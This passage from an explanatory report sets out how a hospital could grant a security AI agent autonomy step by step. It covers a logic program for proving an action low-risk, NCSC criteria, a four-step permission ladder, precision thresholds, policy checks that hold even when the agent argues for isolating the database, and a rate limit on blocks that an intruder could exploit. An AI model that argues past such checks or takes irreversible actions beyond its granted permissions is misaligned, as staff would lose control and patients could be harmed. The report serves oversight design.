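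This is a vendor's survey, and its figures should be treated with caution. Palmer calls the respondents cybersecurity teams, but IT-Online's *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (2026) calls them threat intelligence teams, a narrower group. Every percentage in the two articles is a multiple of 5, which could result from rounding or from a sample of only 20. Respondents complained most often about alert noise and false positives (65 per cent), much as in Alahmadi and colleagues' study.

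### What logic can add to a proof of low risk

The hospital wants to know whether blocking the portal's connection to the database is safe for the ward. It can write down which services use each connection and which services are essential:

```
action(blockPortal).
cuts(blockPortal, portal, database).
uses(testResults, portal, database).
uses(allergyLookup, workstation, database).
essential(allergyLookup).

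stops(A, S) :- cuts(A, X, Y), uses(S, X, Y).
harmful(A)  :- stops(A, S), essential(S).
lowRisk(A)  :- action(A), not harmful(A).
```

The block stops only the test results, which aren't on the essential list, so the program derives `lowRisk(blockPortal)`. Isolating the database would be harmful because it would also cut the workstation's connection. With hundreds of services, some depending on others, a tired person will probably miss a dependency, but a program can follow every one in the list.

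Under the closed-world assumption, the conclusion holds only if the list of uses is complete. If the ward recently bought tablets that fetch allergy information through the portal, and nobody added them to the list, the program will give the same answer and nurses will lose access to that information. One of the research questions ITPro lists is about this gap, namely whether AI can analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect.

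Logs alone can't establish that staff never use an unlisted route. If they use one on a random day in every 30 on average, there is a 5 per cent chance that 90 days of logs won't include it. For a route they use about once a year, such as a fallback during maintenance, the chance is 78 per cent.

Another research question is whether AI can examine a system and its program files to show every network call the system could make, including calls that haven't happened yet. But a program may read the address it connects to from a settings file, and a cautious analysis would then have to assume that it could connect anywhere.

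The hospital can close part of the gap itself. If its firewall permits only listed connections, the list of connections will be complete, but the list of what people use them for may not be. Staff can check the uses by blocking the portal's connection for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, with people on the ward ready to report anything that stops working.

With logic, staff can check the claim "this action is low-risk" by testing a short list of facts and the assumption that none are missing. Logic can't determine which services are essential or how much disruption counts as low risk.

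### Granting autonomy one action at a time

The NCSC's advice from August 2026 is to assess first how much autonomy a system actually needs, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The hospital can follow it by giving permission for one action on one machine under stated conditions, instead of declaring the whole agent trustworthy. The NCSC's five criteria separate three of the agent's possible actions clearly:

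| | Summarise overnight alarms | Block the portal from the database for ten minutes | Isolate the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The staff who read the summary | One connection | Everyone who uses the records |
| Impact of a mistake | Staff may overlook an alarm | Patients wait for test results | Nurses can't look up allergies |
| Criticality | Low | Low | High |
| Predictability | Staff can compare it with the alarms | High, after trial blocks | Depends on how old the printed list is |
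| Reversibility | Staff can reread the alarms | The block ends by itself | Staff can reconnect it, but can't undo a wrong dose |

The hospital should treat isolating the database as irreversible, even though an engineer can reconnect it in a minute, because a patient could be harmed during that minute.

Permissions can then grow in four steps:

1. The agent only gives advice. Before relying on it, staff need its precision on recent alarms and their own rates of following correct and wrong advice.
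2. The agent prepares a reversible action, and a person approves or rejects it. It also logs what it would have done alone, so that staff can later compare its choices with what turned out to be true.
3. The agent takes that action alone. The log must show that it is right often enough, and tests must show that the action affects only what it should and that staff can undo it.
4. The agent takes an irreversible action alone, in a narrow case that the hospital has defined in advance. A track record can't justify this step without enforced limits.

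How often is often enough at step 3 depends on the stakes. Let $b$ be what a correct action saves compared with waiting for a person, $c$ the cost of an unnecessary one, and $p$ the share of the agent's actions that are correct. Acting alone is worthwhile on average when $p\,b > (1-p)\,c$, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the benefit of stopping a theft early is nine times the harm of a ten-minute portal outage, the agent needs a precision above 10 per cent. If isolating the database unnecessarily does nine times as much harm as a correct isolation prevents, the agent needs a precision above 90 per cent. The detector with a precision of 2 per cent meets neither threshold. Staff have to choose these ratios, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

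The undo procedure needs its own tests, which the hospital can run cheaply on a copy of its network. About 300 successful tests in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the procedure fails less than 1 per cent of the time, if the copy behaves like the real network.

By the same arithmetic, however, step 4 would take about 3,000 decisions without a mistake to show that the agent wrongly isolates the database less than once in 1,000 decisions. A hospital that faces this decision twice a year would need 1,500 years to collect that many. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to simulate.

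The hospital's norms already define one narrow case, in which a person or an independent source has confirmed a theft and the ward's printed list is less than four hours old. Before allowing the agent to isolate the database on its own in that case, the hospital should verify that the policy check blocks isolation in every other case, even when the agent argues for it. It should also hold a drill in which the ward works from the printed list, and name a manager who will answer for the result. Deleting records can remain forbidden, because no emergency in the hospital's plans requires it.

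An intruder who learns that the agent blocks the portal after a suspicious download could trigger repeated blocks and keep patients out all day. The permission should include a limit, such as three blocks a day, after which the agent has to ask. The permission should also lapse whenever the model, the rules or the portal's connections change. The agent then goes back to step 2 for that action, because its record dates from before the change.
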